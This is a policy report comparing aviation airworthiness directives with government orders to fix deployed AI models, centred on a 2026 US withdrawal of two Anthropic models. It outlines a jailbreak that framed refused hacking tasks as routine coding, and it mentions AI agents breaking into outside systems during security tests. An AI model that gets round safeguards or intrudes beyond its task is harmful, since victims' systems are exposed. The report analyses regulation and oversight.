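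The review team included managers from Boeing, Delta, Northwest and the airlines' trade association as well as FAA officials, so its sympathy for the airlines should be treated with some caution. But it criticised the airlines' workmanship, and no one it interviewed at the airlines, Boeing or the FAA thought the grounded aircraft posed an immediate danger. The inspectors had a reasonable defence, since Part 39 contains no exception for harmless differences. The team said that inspectors may use professional judgement to decide whether a difference amounts to a violation, but that they had no formal process or training for doing so. A later FAA committee report lists new guidance for inspectors and an updated order on alternative methods.

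### How well airlines comply

In the 2008 audit, inspectors reviewed compliance with 5,628 directives across the airlines' fleets and reported a rate of 98%. This does not mean that 98% of aircraft complied, because in the first phase inspectors had to examine the full work records for only one aircraft per directive. At an airline managing 3,000 directives, the remaining 2% would be about 60, although many of the problems could be as minor as those on the MD-80.

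An earlier GAO audit of large commercial carriers concluded that the FAA's oversight was inadequate. When auditors accompanied FAA inspectors on ten routine inspections, the inspectors checked compliance with a directive on only two. Airlines did not have to report that they had done the work, and inspectors had to report only violations, so the FAA could not calculate how many airlines complied.

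Eastern Air Lines flew two aircraft for almost six years without complying with a landing-gear directive. One made more than 10,000 flights before the gear failed and damaged the aircraft. Eastern also operated 37 aircraft on over 1,100 flights in six days without properly carrying out required crack inspections. The FAA fined it $9.5 million for these and other violations, after inspectors had missed the landing-gear violation for years.

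In April 1988, an Aloha Airlines 737 lost the upper part of its cabin in flight, killing one person. Six months earlier, the FAA had issued a directive on deterioration in the 737's fuselage. It required visual inspections, and further technical checks if mechanics found cracks. Aloha's records did not document those further checks, and FAA records contained no evidence that an inspector had verified compliance.

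GAO recommended that the FAA check directives at every routine inspection and record what it found. In later work on ageing aircraft, GAO noted that the FAA was collecting compliance data once but did not plan to do so regularly, because it believed other methods were sufficient. The crack-inspection directive that Southwest violated was a response to the Aloha accident. According to DOT OIG, the FAA's internal reviews had found by April 2007 that its principal maintenance inspector for Southwest was complicit in letting the airline fly aircraft in violation. The industry-wide audit began eleven months later. DOT OIG's *Actions Needed to Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs* (2008) warned that the breakdowns at Southwest could reflect weaknesses across the system.

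The FAA remains short of inspectors. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026) reports that the inspector general found too few resources for overseeing United Airlines' maintenance. Behm (2026), testifying to Congress for the inspector general's office, reported that inspector shortages make it difficult for the FAA to complete all required safety inspections. Both findings concern general maintenance oversight, but the same inspectors check compliance with directives.

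### Delay, and what accident rates can prove

Delays in issuing directives are harder to detect than violations, because operators break no rule until the FAA issues the directive. An engineer in the FAA's helicopter division reported such delays as a whistleblower, and an investigation confirmed them. Federal News Network's *FAA failures led to unsafe flying conditions* (2010) reports that the division had a substantial backlog of unissued directives at the end of 2009. Three investigations had been open for about seven years. The US Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, concluded that the delays had left some helicopters unsafe for years.

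The fatal accident rate in US commercial aviation nevertheless fell by about 65% between 1997 and 2007, according to unofficial figures from the AD Compliance Review Team. Directives probably contributed, but airlines also installed systems that warn pilots when they are about to fly into terrain, and companies shared more safety information with the FAA. GAO found that mechanical failures were a factor in 40% of airline accidents, so most accidents involved no fault of the kind that directives usually correct. To isolate the effect of directives, researchers would need to compare similar fleets with and without them, but a regulator that knows about a danger cannot leave half the aircraft unrepaired for a comparison.

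## How does aviation correct software and neural networks?

Regulators already use directives to correct software. The Honeywell directive required replacement engine-control software, and the FAA's 2020 directive on the 737 MAX required new flight-control software. A directive to correct AI would therefore have precedents for changing code in a product that people already use. Airlines can install software much faster than landing gear, but the speed helps only if engineers have a version they trust. That trust is harder to establish for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions that an engineer wrote.

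### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes US accident records. The crew diverted to Tampa. The autopilot corrected the dive after four or five seconds, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators. The dive probably happened during a switchover involving the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which send commands to the surfaces that control the aircraft's pitch and roll.

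On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. According to its alert to airlines, Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), the problem affected only the ELAC B computer running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators at the tail could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier software on the same computer did not have this weakness, so Airbus told airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight.

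EASA made the instruction compulsory the same day with an emergency directive that took effect on 29 November, and the FAA issued its own. An affected aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. Once they had done it, nobody could put L104 back on that aircraft.

Mechanics first checked the part numbers of both ELACs. If the aircraft could load software directly, they uploaded L103+ to one computer and confirmed its new part number before doing the same with the other. Otherwise they replaced both computers. Airbus estimated three hours of labour. The part numbers are worth checking because, on ELACs that accept uploads, the hardware part numbers for the two versions differ only in the last digit.

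*Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (Reuters, 2025) cites industry sources who said the recall involved about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service. The sources expected about two-thirds to be grounded only briefly, but said hundreds might need new hardware and spend weeks out of service. By 1 December, three days after the alert, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work, according to an update from Airbus (2025). The order came 29 days after the JetBlue flight, and operators carried out most of it in little more than a weekend.

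The FAA estimated in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the published version of its emergency directive, that the order covered 2,007 US aircraft. Only about 550 might need the change, at a labour cost of $255 each, although the FAA had no figure for parts. The directive covered the other aircraft because it also prohibited owners from converting them to the affected configuration.

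The NTSB had not finished its investigation by May 2026, so the precise cause was still uncertain. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) offered an explanation that he acknowledged was a guess. A high-energy particle can flip a single bit of data in a computer from 0 to 1 or back. Aircraft systems usually tolerate this because several channels make the same calculation and outvote the one with the error. Software can add protection. For example, the Airbus A380's landing-gear software, which Daniels helped to write, kept three copies of all critical data so that the system could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another.

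Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not check and the software did not protect well enough. Thales, which makes the computer, told Reuters that the function in question depended on software Thales was not responsible for.

EASA could act without settling any of this, because Airbus had an earlier version without the weakness. The 737 MAX had no such version of MCAS, so it had to wait for new software. But going back to old software can remove improvements. Airbus listed L104 as supporting a package called "Safety Beyond Standard", so airlines probably lost some useful functions when they went back.

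The original emergency directive from EASA (2025) named L103+ as the only acceptable replacement. In July 2026, after two weeks of consultation in April, EASA replaced it with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026). The new directive still bans L104 on the affected aircraft but accepts any later ELAC that Airbus approves for installation, so airlines can adopt an improved version without asking for an alternative method of compliance. It also requires airlines to update those aircraft's flight manuals.

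### Switching a 787 off and on again

Reverting to an earlier version does not help if the fault has been in the software from the beginning. The FAA faced several such faults on the Boeing 787, and for some of them it ordered airlines to switch the power off periodically while Boeing worked on new software.

Boeing found one of these faults in laboratory testing. The units that control the 787's generators contain a software counter that overflows, or passes the largest number it can hold, after 248 days of continuous power. The unit then goes into a failsafe mode. If mechanics had powered up all four main units at the same time, they would all fail together, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, even in flight. The software probably uses a common type of 32-bit counter that counts hundredths of a second, which would overflow after 248.6 days.

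The FAA's order, published in the Federal Register (2015), took effect on 1 May 2015 without prior public comment. It required airlines to switch off each 787's electrical power at least once every 120 days. Each power-down took about an hour of labour and cost $85. The counter overflowed after 248 days, so an airline that missed one power-down would still reach the next, at day 240, in time. The FAA described the order as an interim action.

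Boeing issued its first service bulletin for the new software in December 2015. In August 2017, the FAA proposed making the software compulsory. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) did so and gave airlines until November 2019 to install the fix, almost four years after Boeing's first bulletin.

This delay is easier to defend than the delays with the MD-80 wiring. Switching off the power resets the counter, so an airline that did this on schedule would never encounter the failure. The 2018 directive on the 737 MAX was a much weaker interim action because it depended on pilots' reactions.

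The new generator software took five hours to install, but some aircraft had to have two other sets of programs updated first or at the same time, which could take another 16 hours. Boeing asked the FAA to let airlines install later versions without special permission each time. The FAA agreed, but only for versions that it or authorised Boeing staff had approved as part of the aircraft's type design.

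In another 787 fault, the three modules that process flight-control commands might all reset together after 22 days of continuous power, and the control surfaces could then briefly stop responding to the pilots. FAA (2020), which proposed a permanent fix, explained that a 2016 directive had required airlines to repeatedly switch the power to the modules or the whole aircraft off and on.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) ended that routine by requiring new flight-control software, which also corrected false airspeed readings and a fault in panels on the front of the wing. American Airlines wanted credit for having already installed an older version of the maintenance system's software. The FAA refused because the maintenance system needed the latest version to work properly with the new flight-control software.

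In March 2020, the FAA issued a third power-cycling order, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), warning that a 787 might lose its check for out-of-date data after 51 days of continuous power. If a network switch also failed, the pilots could see false airspeed, altitude or engine readings that looked valid. The directive covered 196 US aircraft, and the FAA again labelled it an interim action. Unlike the 2015 order, this one did not attribute the fault to a counter.

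Instructions to pilots can also reduce a risk until a software fix is ready. In 2020, the FAA ordered 787 crews to monitor raw navigation data during certain landing approaches and to abandon the approach if the aircraft deviated too far. After Boeing developed a software update, a later directive added a requirement to install it.

### What makes a software fix acceptable

Manufacturers normally show that flight software is acceptable by following DO-178C, a standard that Daniels helped to write. The FAA and EASA recognise it as a way to meet their rules, although a company may propose another way. The standard grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 at level D.

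Much of this work is tracing requirements. Engineers start with what the aircraft needs, derive requirements for the software, and link each one to code and tests. They also trace backward, which reveals code that serves no stated requirement.

At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a warning should sound only if two sensors disagree and the aircraft is airborne. Engineers would need one test where the sensors agree in flight, one where they disagree on the ground, and one where they disagree in flight.

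Version control identifies the software those tests apply to. Each release has its own identifier, and the manufacturer keeps the source code, tools and records needed to reproduce it. Engineers record faults in problem reports and link each change to the reason for it. Without these records, Airbus could not have told airlines that L104 was affected and L103+ was not, and a mechanic could not have confirmed the change by reading a part number.

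When engineers change approved software, they work out which requirements, code, data and timings the change could affect, then review and test those parts again rather than everything. They also rerun older tests to catch regressions, which are faults that an update introduces into previously acceptable behaviour. For the 787's generator software, this would mean finding every function that uses the counter and checking each one with the new counter.

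DO-178C is much better at showing that software meets its requirements than at showing that the requirements are right. MCAS relied on a single sensor because its designers specified it that way, so testing against that specification would not have led them to add a second.

The A320 case may show a similar weakness. Guidance published alongside DO-178C already described ways to protect software from flipped bits, including storing three copies of critical values. If Daniels is right, L104 reached thousands of aircraft without enough of this protection. He was surprised that the incident happened so soon after the new version came out, and inferred that flipped bits are fairly common but most aircraft systems handle them.

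### When a change needs new approval

Under US rules, a design change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that matters for airworthiness. Every other change is major (§ 21.93). The FAA can let a manufacturer make minor changes under an agreed procedure without first submitting the supporting data. For a major change, the manufacturer must submit that data and show that the altered design meets the applicable requirements.

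Changing a few lines of code can count as a major change. Under EASA's guidance, a change to level A or B code is normally major if a failure could have serious effects. The guidance makes an exception if engineers only adjust a value within a range they have already verified.

Most major changes do not require a new type certificate. Under § 21.19, a manufacturer needs one only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole design again. Otherwise, the change is added to the existing certificate. The 787 received several rounds of new software this way while airlines kept flying it.

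Regulators also delegate some approvals. Airbus approved the technical content of its A320 alert itself, using authority that EASA grants to qualified design organisations. This saved time when every affected aircraft needed a fix before its next flight. But EASA was relying on the judgement of the company whose software had caused the problem, as the FAA had relied on Boeing's before the 737 MAX accidents. The risk was smaller with the A320 because L103+ was an older version with a record in service, and because EASA itself ordered the change in an emergency directive.

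### Why a neural network does not fit DO-178C

Suppose an aircraft uses a neural network to find the runway in camera images. The program that runs the network could be short, ordinary code, which engineers could trace and test under DO-178C. But the network's ability to recognise a runway depends on its weights. Training sets them together, so an engineer cannot link a particular weight to a requirement.

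Checking how much of the code has run during testing would also reveal little. The network does much the same arithmetic on every image, so a few images might run every line of code even if the network fails in fog or mistakes a road for a runway.

EASA's approach is learning assurance, which means examining how a developer collected the data, trained the network and tested it. Under EASA's 2024 guidance, the developer defines the conditions in which the network will operate and shows that the data represent them. For the runway network, those conditions would include different runways, weather, lighting and camera angles. The developer then tests the network on images not used in training and checks that small changes to an image do not cause large errors. Engineers often have to convert a trained network to run on an aircraft's computer. The conversion can alter the network's outputs, so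 they must test the converted version too.

In November 2025, EASA turned this approach into a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, and opened it for comment until February 2026. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, which requires aviation rules to take account of the act's requirements for high-risk AI. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

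The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is less detailed. It sets out principles and future work but does not give manufacturers a method for getting a neural network approved. In 2019, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE began joint work on ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning. Regulators could eventually accept it for neural networks as they accept DO-178C for conventional code.

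### Frozen networks and networks that keep learning

The FAA's roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which finishes its training before use, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that the developer froze before approval. Freezing a model keeps its test results relevant, because the weights on the aircraft remain the ones the developer tested.

A network that learned in service could gradually diverge from the approved version. Two aircraft that left the factory with identical networks might behave differently after a year on different routes. A directive would then be hard to justify under the two-part test in Part 39, because a fault that one network learned on its own would be weak evidence about the others.

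Developers can still improve a frozen network. If the runway network performed badly in snow, airlines could send the images to the developer, who could retrain it on the ground. The retrained network would be a new version and would need approval under the ordinary rules on design changes before any aircraft used it. Until then, a regulator could forbid pilots from using the network in snow, much as the FAA limited how long a 787 could stay powered on.

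The proposals leave open the difficult question of how many old tests to repeat. Engineers can often show that a change to ordinary code affects only part of the program, but retraining a neural network can alter every weight. It might improve performance in snow and worsen it in rain. The safest approach would be to repeat the full set of tests on the new version, including those for conditions in which the old one worked well. EASA's exception for values within a verified range would rarely help, because testing one set of weights does not verify the many other combinations that retraining could produce.

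NPA 2025-07 covers supervised learning, in which a network trains on examples with the correct answers, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns without them. It applies to AI that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Developers of frontier AI models use reinforcement learning extensively, so those models would fall outside the proposal.

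## Have governments already ordered or secured fixes to deployed AI models?

Frontier AI models fall outside aviation's rules, but governments have begun to apply other laws to them. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic, an American developer, to withdraw two models three days after their release. Anthropic added a new safeguard classifier, and the public model returned on 1 July. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand a fix or a recall, but by early November it had only asked developers for information.

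### Three days after release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same model, which is very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers that block requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

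Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Broadly, they took a task that Fable 5 would normally refuse and presented it as routine programming work, and the model identified vulnerabilities in the code they gave it. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon took its report to administration officials on the evening of 11 June. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

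On 12 June, officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its new model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Anthropic received a formal order from the Commerce Department at 5.21 pm, and by about 10 pm users had lost access to Fable 5.

The order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, or face civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's employees. The order did not require a complete shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality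 in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not explain what those users could do with them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had watched a demonstration of the technique and found that it revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

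Anthropic added in its 30 June account that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But when the company tried the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and older models.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and reached a similar view. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that she found the researchers had to do manual work to turn the model's output into test scripts. She also argued that people defending software need exactly this kind of help. About 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They pointed out that other models, including open-source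 ones, could already review code for flaws in much the same way.

The jailbreak, as demonstrated, probably gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic chose Moussouris, and many signatories had a professional interest in keeping the tools, but other researchers could easily check the claim about rival models. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the capabilities in the Amazon report as nothing new.

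Fable 5 shared a model with Mythos 5, so the administration also worried that a broader jailbreak than the one demonstrated might give the public Mythos's full hacking abilities. An official told Axios that the government did not consider other models national security threats because none exceeded the bar set by Mythos. Anthropic answered that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, though it thought somebody probably would eventually.

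To justify a withdrawal on this ground, the government needed some estimate of how likely a narrow bypass was to lead to a broad one, much as the FAA estimates how often a failed part leads to a crash. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Lutnick's letter to Anthropic included no estimate of that likelihood, so outsiders cannot judge whether the evaluation was sound.

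The two sides also disagree about who was unreasonable. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, claimed that the government warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A White House official called export controls "a last resort", according to Politico, as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. These accounts fit Anthropic's on the main point, that officials asked for a withdrawal and the company thought the evidence too weak. Anthropic's complaint about missing details needs some qualification, since it had already seen the Amazon report and shared it with Moussouris.

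### The new classifier

Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon for about two weeks and trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the report. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. Anthropic does not mention any change to Fable 5's weights, so the model itself seems unchanged.

Anthropic claims that the new safeguards block the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop reported 99.9%, which would mean up to ten times fewer failures, but Anthropic's post does not go that far. Both figures cover only that technique and do not show how well the safeguards block others. Anthropic also admitted that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often.

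Moussouris had warned that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. If Anthropic's figure is right, she was too pessimistic about blocking this particular technique. Her second warning was more accurate, because programmers who never intended to attack anything now lose access to Fable 5 for some of their work.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both sets "extraordinarily strong". If so, their view supports the fix but raises doubts about the order. The government had considered the earlier safeguards too weak to leave in service, yet Kessler had told Congress that the department assessed such risks at CAISI. A published test report from CAISI would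 be much better evidence than one sentence from the company under test.

### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, which stayed restricted. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list "at any time".

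He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days offline by the count in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected US organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed wider access.

Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of the risk of diversion. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* could not establish which changes or assurances persuaded officials. The classifier was presumably one of them. But Anthropic had also promised to give the government earlier access to future models, report serious jailbreaks, and dedicate staff and computing power to joint research. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick cited a commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. The return may therefore have depended partly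 on promises about future models, which did not affect whether the jailbreak still worked on Fable 5.

### Was it an airworthiness directive for AI?

The A320 software recall of November 2025 is the closest aviation case, since it also involved an urgent fix to software already in wide use.

| Step | A320 emergency directive | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Public, naming the faulty software and what it could do | Private letter citing foreign military intelligence, without technical details |
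| Legal basis | Rules written for unsafe aircraft | Export-control law, in a new use |
| Products covered | Aircraft with a specific computer and software version | Two named models from one company |
| Required correction | Return to the earlier version, L103+ | None |
| Return to service | Each aircraft could fly once mechanics finished the work | Commerce decided after negotiations |
| Later comment | EASA consulted before replacing the directive | No public comment stage |

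The FAA also had no repair to order when it grounded the Elixir, so the missing correction is less unusual than it may seem. But the FAA acted publicly, so any owner could read why the aircraft was grounded and what was still unknown. Anthropic's customers had to rely on the company's statements and a letter that leaked to the press.

A bigger difference is how the restriction ended. The FAA's 2020 directive on the 737 MAX set out in public what each aircraft needed before it could fly again, but no comparable document followed the Fable order. In his public statement, Lutnick withdrew the controls without requiring Anthropic to keep the new classifier, whereas the A320 directive prohibits anyone from reinstalling the faulty version. The missing requirement matters because Anthropic plans to refine the classifier so that it blocks fewer harmless requests, and a careless adjustment could let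 the old technique through again.

The order was also broad for the problem it addressed. Fable 5 has many uses besides finding software vulnerabilities, and users lost all of them. Foreign governments that used Mythos to find weaknesses in their own critical systems lost access too. In Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the former Trump adviser Dean Ball calls the move "baffling", given that the administration was loosening controls on selling advanced chips to China. An aviation regulator would often restrict only the dangerous operation, such as flight above a certain speed. Anthropic's eventual fix worked more like that, diverting certain requests to another model and leaving the rest alone.

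The government showed that it could get a hosted model out of use less than five hours after the letter, without users having to install anything. The process before the letter was weaker. Nobody outside the government could see how officials moved from Amazon's report to a finding of danger. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision, but argued that the law did not require them to. Even in urgent cases, the FAA does a full risk analysis afterwards.

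### The legal position in the United States

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. Applying one to an AI model and treating access to a model as an export were both new.

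The letter cited two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The regulation fits the order poorly because the order applied to foreign nationals of every country, including close allies.

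Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether a foreigner who uses an AI model over the internet receives an export at all. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". A Fable 5 user receives answers, while the weights, design and source code stay on the company's servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it said so in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress is also considering a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS doesn't already have it.

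The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. This can transfer some of the original's abilities without anyone seeing its weights, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing it. *Harvard Law Review* finds this reply unconvincing because people can also, with difficulty, reverse engineer ordinary software from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules on releases to foreign nationals exclude that version.

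No court has settled the question. Legion, a legal technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's authority. Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the order, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. Another company could make the same arguments against a similar order, but it would have no precedent to rely on.

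A rule that BIS issued in November did not resolve the matter either, because it covers remote access to advanced chips and servers rather than to models (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule also removed an export control on the weights of advanced models, which the Biden administration had created and the Trump administration had declined to enforce (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). To restrict another model, officials would probably need another individual letter or a new rule.

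An executive order of 2 June 2026 sets a general US policy on new frontier models. Developers may give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with it to choose trusted partners for early use. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the scheme is voluntary and explicitly avoids licensing. The scheme also concentrates on the period before release, whereas an airworthiness directive applies to products already in service.

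The Fable order has made the scheme less voluntary in practice. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the executive order's process. One person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". On the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 partly return, another developer announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, which the government had requested but not ordered.

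Criticism of this approach came from both parties. Six days after the order, members of Congress called it a significant new use of export-control powers that raised questions for the whole industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Keith Self, a Republican, asked at Kessler's hearing whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that more regulation does not necessarily bring more security. In an August letter, senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a clear public framework (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026).

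Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, made much the same point in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop. He considered the Biden administration's proposed AI rules flawed and too complex, but at least predictable. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, as long as it used a transparent process set out in statute. Most of the dispute therefore concerns procedure and evidence, and few of the people involved argued that the government should have no such power.

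### What the European Commission can require

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these requests, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine. The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

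The Commission can start by requesting documents and information under Article 91. Its AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 if the answers are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if the Commission needs to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers that come with the most capable models. The AI Office can appoint independent experts for the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code.

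The Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if this evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Under Article 93, a recall only has to be necessary and appropriate, so on paper the Commission could recall a model without the evaluation it would need to demand a smaller fix. But EU law also requires the Commission's measures to be proportionate, and a recall would be hard to defend without strong technical evidence.

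The AI Office may also open a structured dialogue before the Commission requests anything. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers a way to reduce the danger, the Commission can make that offer binding. This would have suited the Fable case fairly well, because Anthropic could still have designed the classifier and negotiated over its side effects, but would have been legally required to keep its promise.

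So far, the Commission has used its power to request information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, each titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The AI Office also set up channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other providers' models. These channels could eventually serve some of the same functions as defect reports in aviation.

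The Commission's tone hardened after AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

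On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. Aviation regulators also rely on companies' reports, but airlines usually know when one of their aircraft has deviated from its route.

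Virkkunen said that the Commission could open investigations next. It may first have to show that the Act applies. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts doubt the Act covers these incidents, but a Commission representative believes it can if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. The Commission would have a stronger case for applying the Act to a fault like the one in Fable 5, which appeared in a model already on sale.

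Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned the sale and use of AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban could force a developer to change its product, but it works more like a certification requirement than an airworthiness directive, because it applies to every provider from the start, without a finding that a particular model has developed a fault. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission sent questions to app stores, Google Search and Meta about the spread of "nudification" apps, under a separate law on online platforms.

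### Binding promises in Italy

In June 2025, Italy's competition authority opened a consumer-law investigation into whether the Chinese company DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. The authority closed the case in December 2025 by making DeepSeek's proposed commitments binding.

Those commitments were mainly to make warnings clearer and more prominent. This was a reasonable answer to a complaint about what consumers had been told, and the authority could check it by opening the app. But warnings alone do not make a chatbot's answers more accurate, just as new pages in the flight manual did not correct the 737 MAX's software.

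## What would count as an unsafe condition in an AI model?

The Fable 5 order cited foreign military intelligence as a threat but did not identify a fault in the model. A regulator issuing corrective directives would have to identify a fault. It could borrow the test in § 39.5, which requires that an unsafe condition exist in one product and probably exist or develop in others of the same design. For AI, it is easy to tell whether other products share a condition but hard to decide whether that condition is unsafe.

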